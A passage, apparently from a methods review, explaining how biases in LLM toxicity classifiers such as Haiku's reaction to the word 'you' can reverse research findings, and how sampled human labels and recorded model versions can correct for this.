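Errors that differ between the groups are worse, because they can create or reverse an apparent effect. Twitter users who disguised swear words with asterisks may have produced the false improvement in the table's last row. A rewording assistant could instead look worse than it is if the model judging the comments associates "you" with hostility. Such a model might flag one of GPT-3's polite suggestions in the gun debate, which began "I understand that you value guns". When Yue and Vance changed "they" to "you" in harmless replies deep in a thread, the share that Haiku flagged rose from 9.8% to 14.6%.

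The same bias reversed a finding about real conversations. Toxicity fell by 0.12 percentage points per level of reply according to the crowd's labels, but rose by 0.93 points according to Haiku's, because people say "you" more often in replies. Checking overall agreement with human labels would not have exposed the problem. When Haiku rated comments from 0 to 100 and flagged only as many as the crowd did, it agreed with the crowd better than Google's Gemma 3 did (a kappa of 0.31 compared with 0.26). But Haiku's ratings still showed toxicity rising in deeper replies, while Gemma's verdicts showed it falling, as the crowd's did.

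Human labels are a better standard, but results based on them can depend on how many raters are used. Replies to toxic comments were 2.4 times as likely to be toxic as other replies when the researchers used the majority label from all raters, but only 1.6 times as likely when they used one rater's label per comment.

Researchers can limit the damage by using human labels to correct the model's count. People label a random sample of comments from both groups without knowing which group each comment came from. Yue and Vance's version of this method chooses the most informative comments to label, and in their simulations, 1,000 labels were enough to rule out Haiku's false rise. Researchers also need to record exactly which model and prompt they used. Hartmann and colleagues point out that the name of OpenAI's moderation model always refers to the latest version, so the model can change during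 an experiment, as Perspective did.
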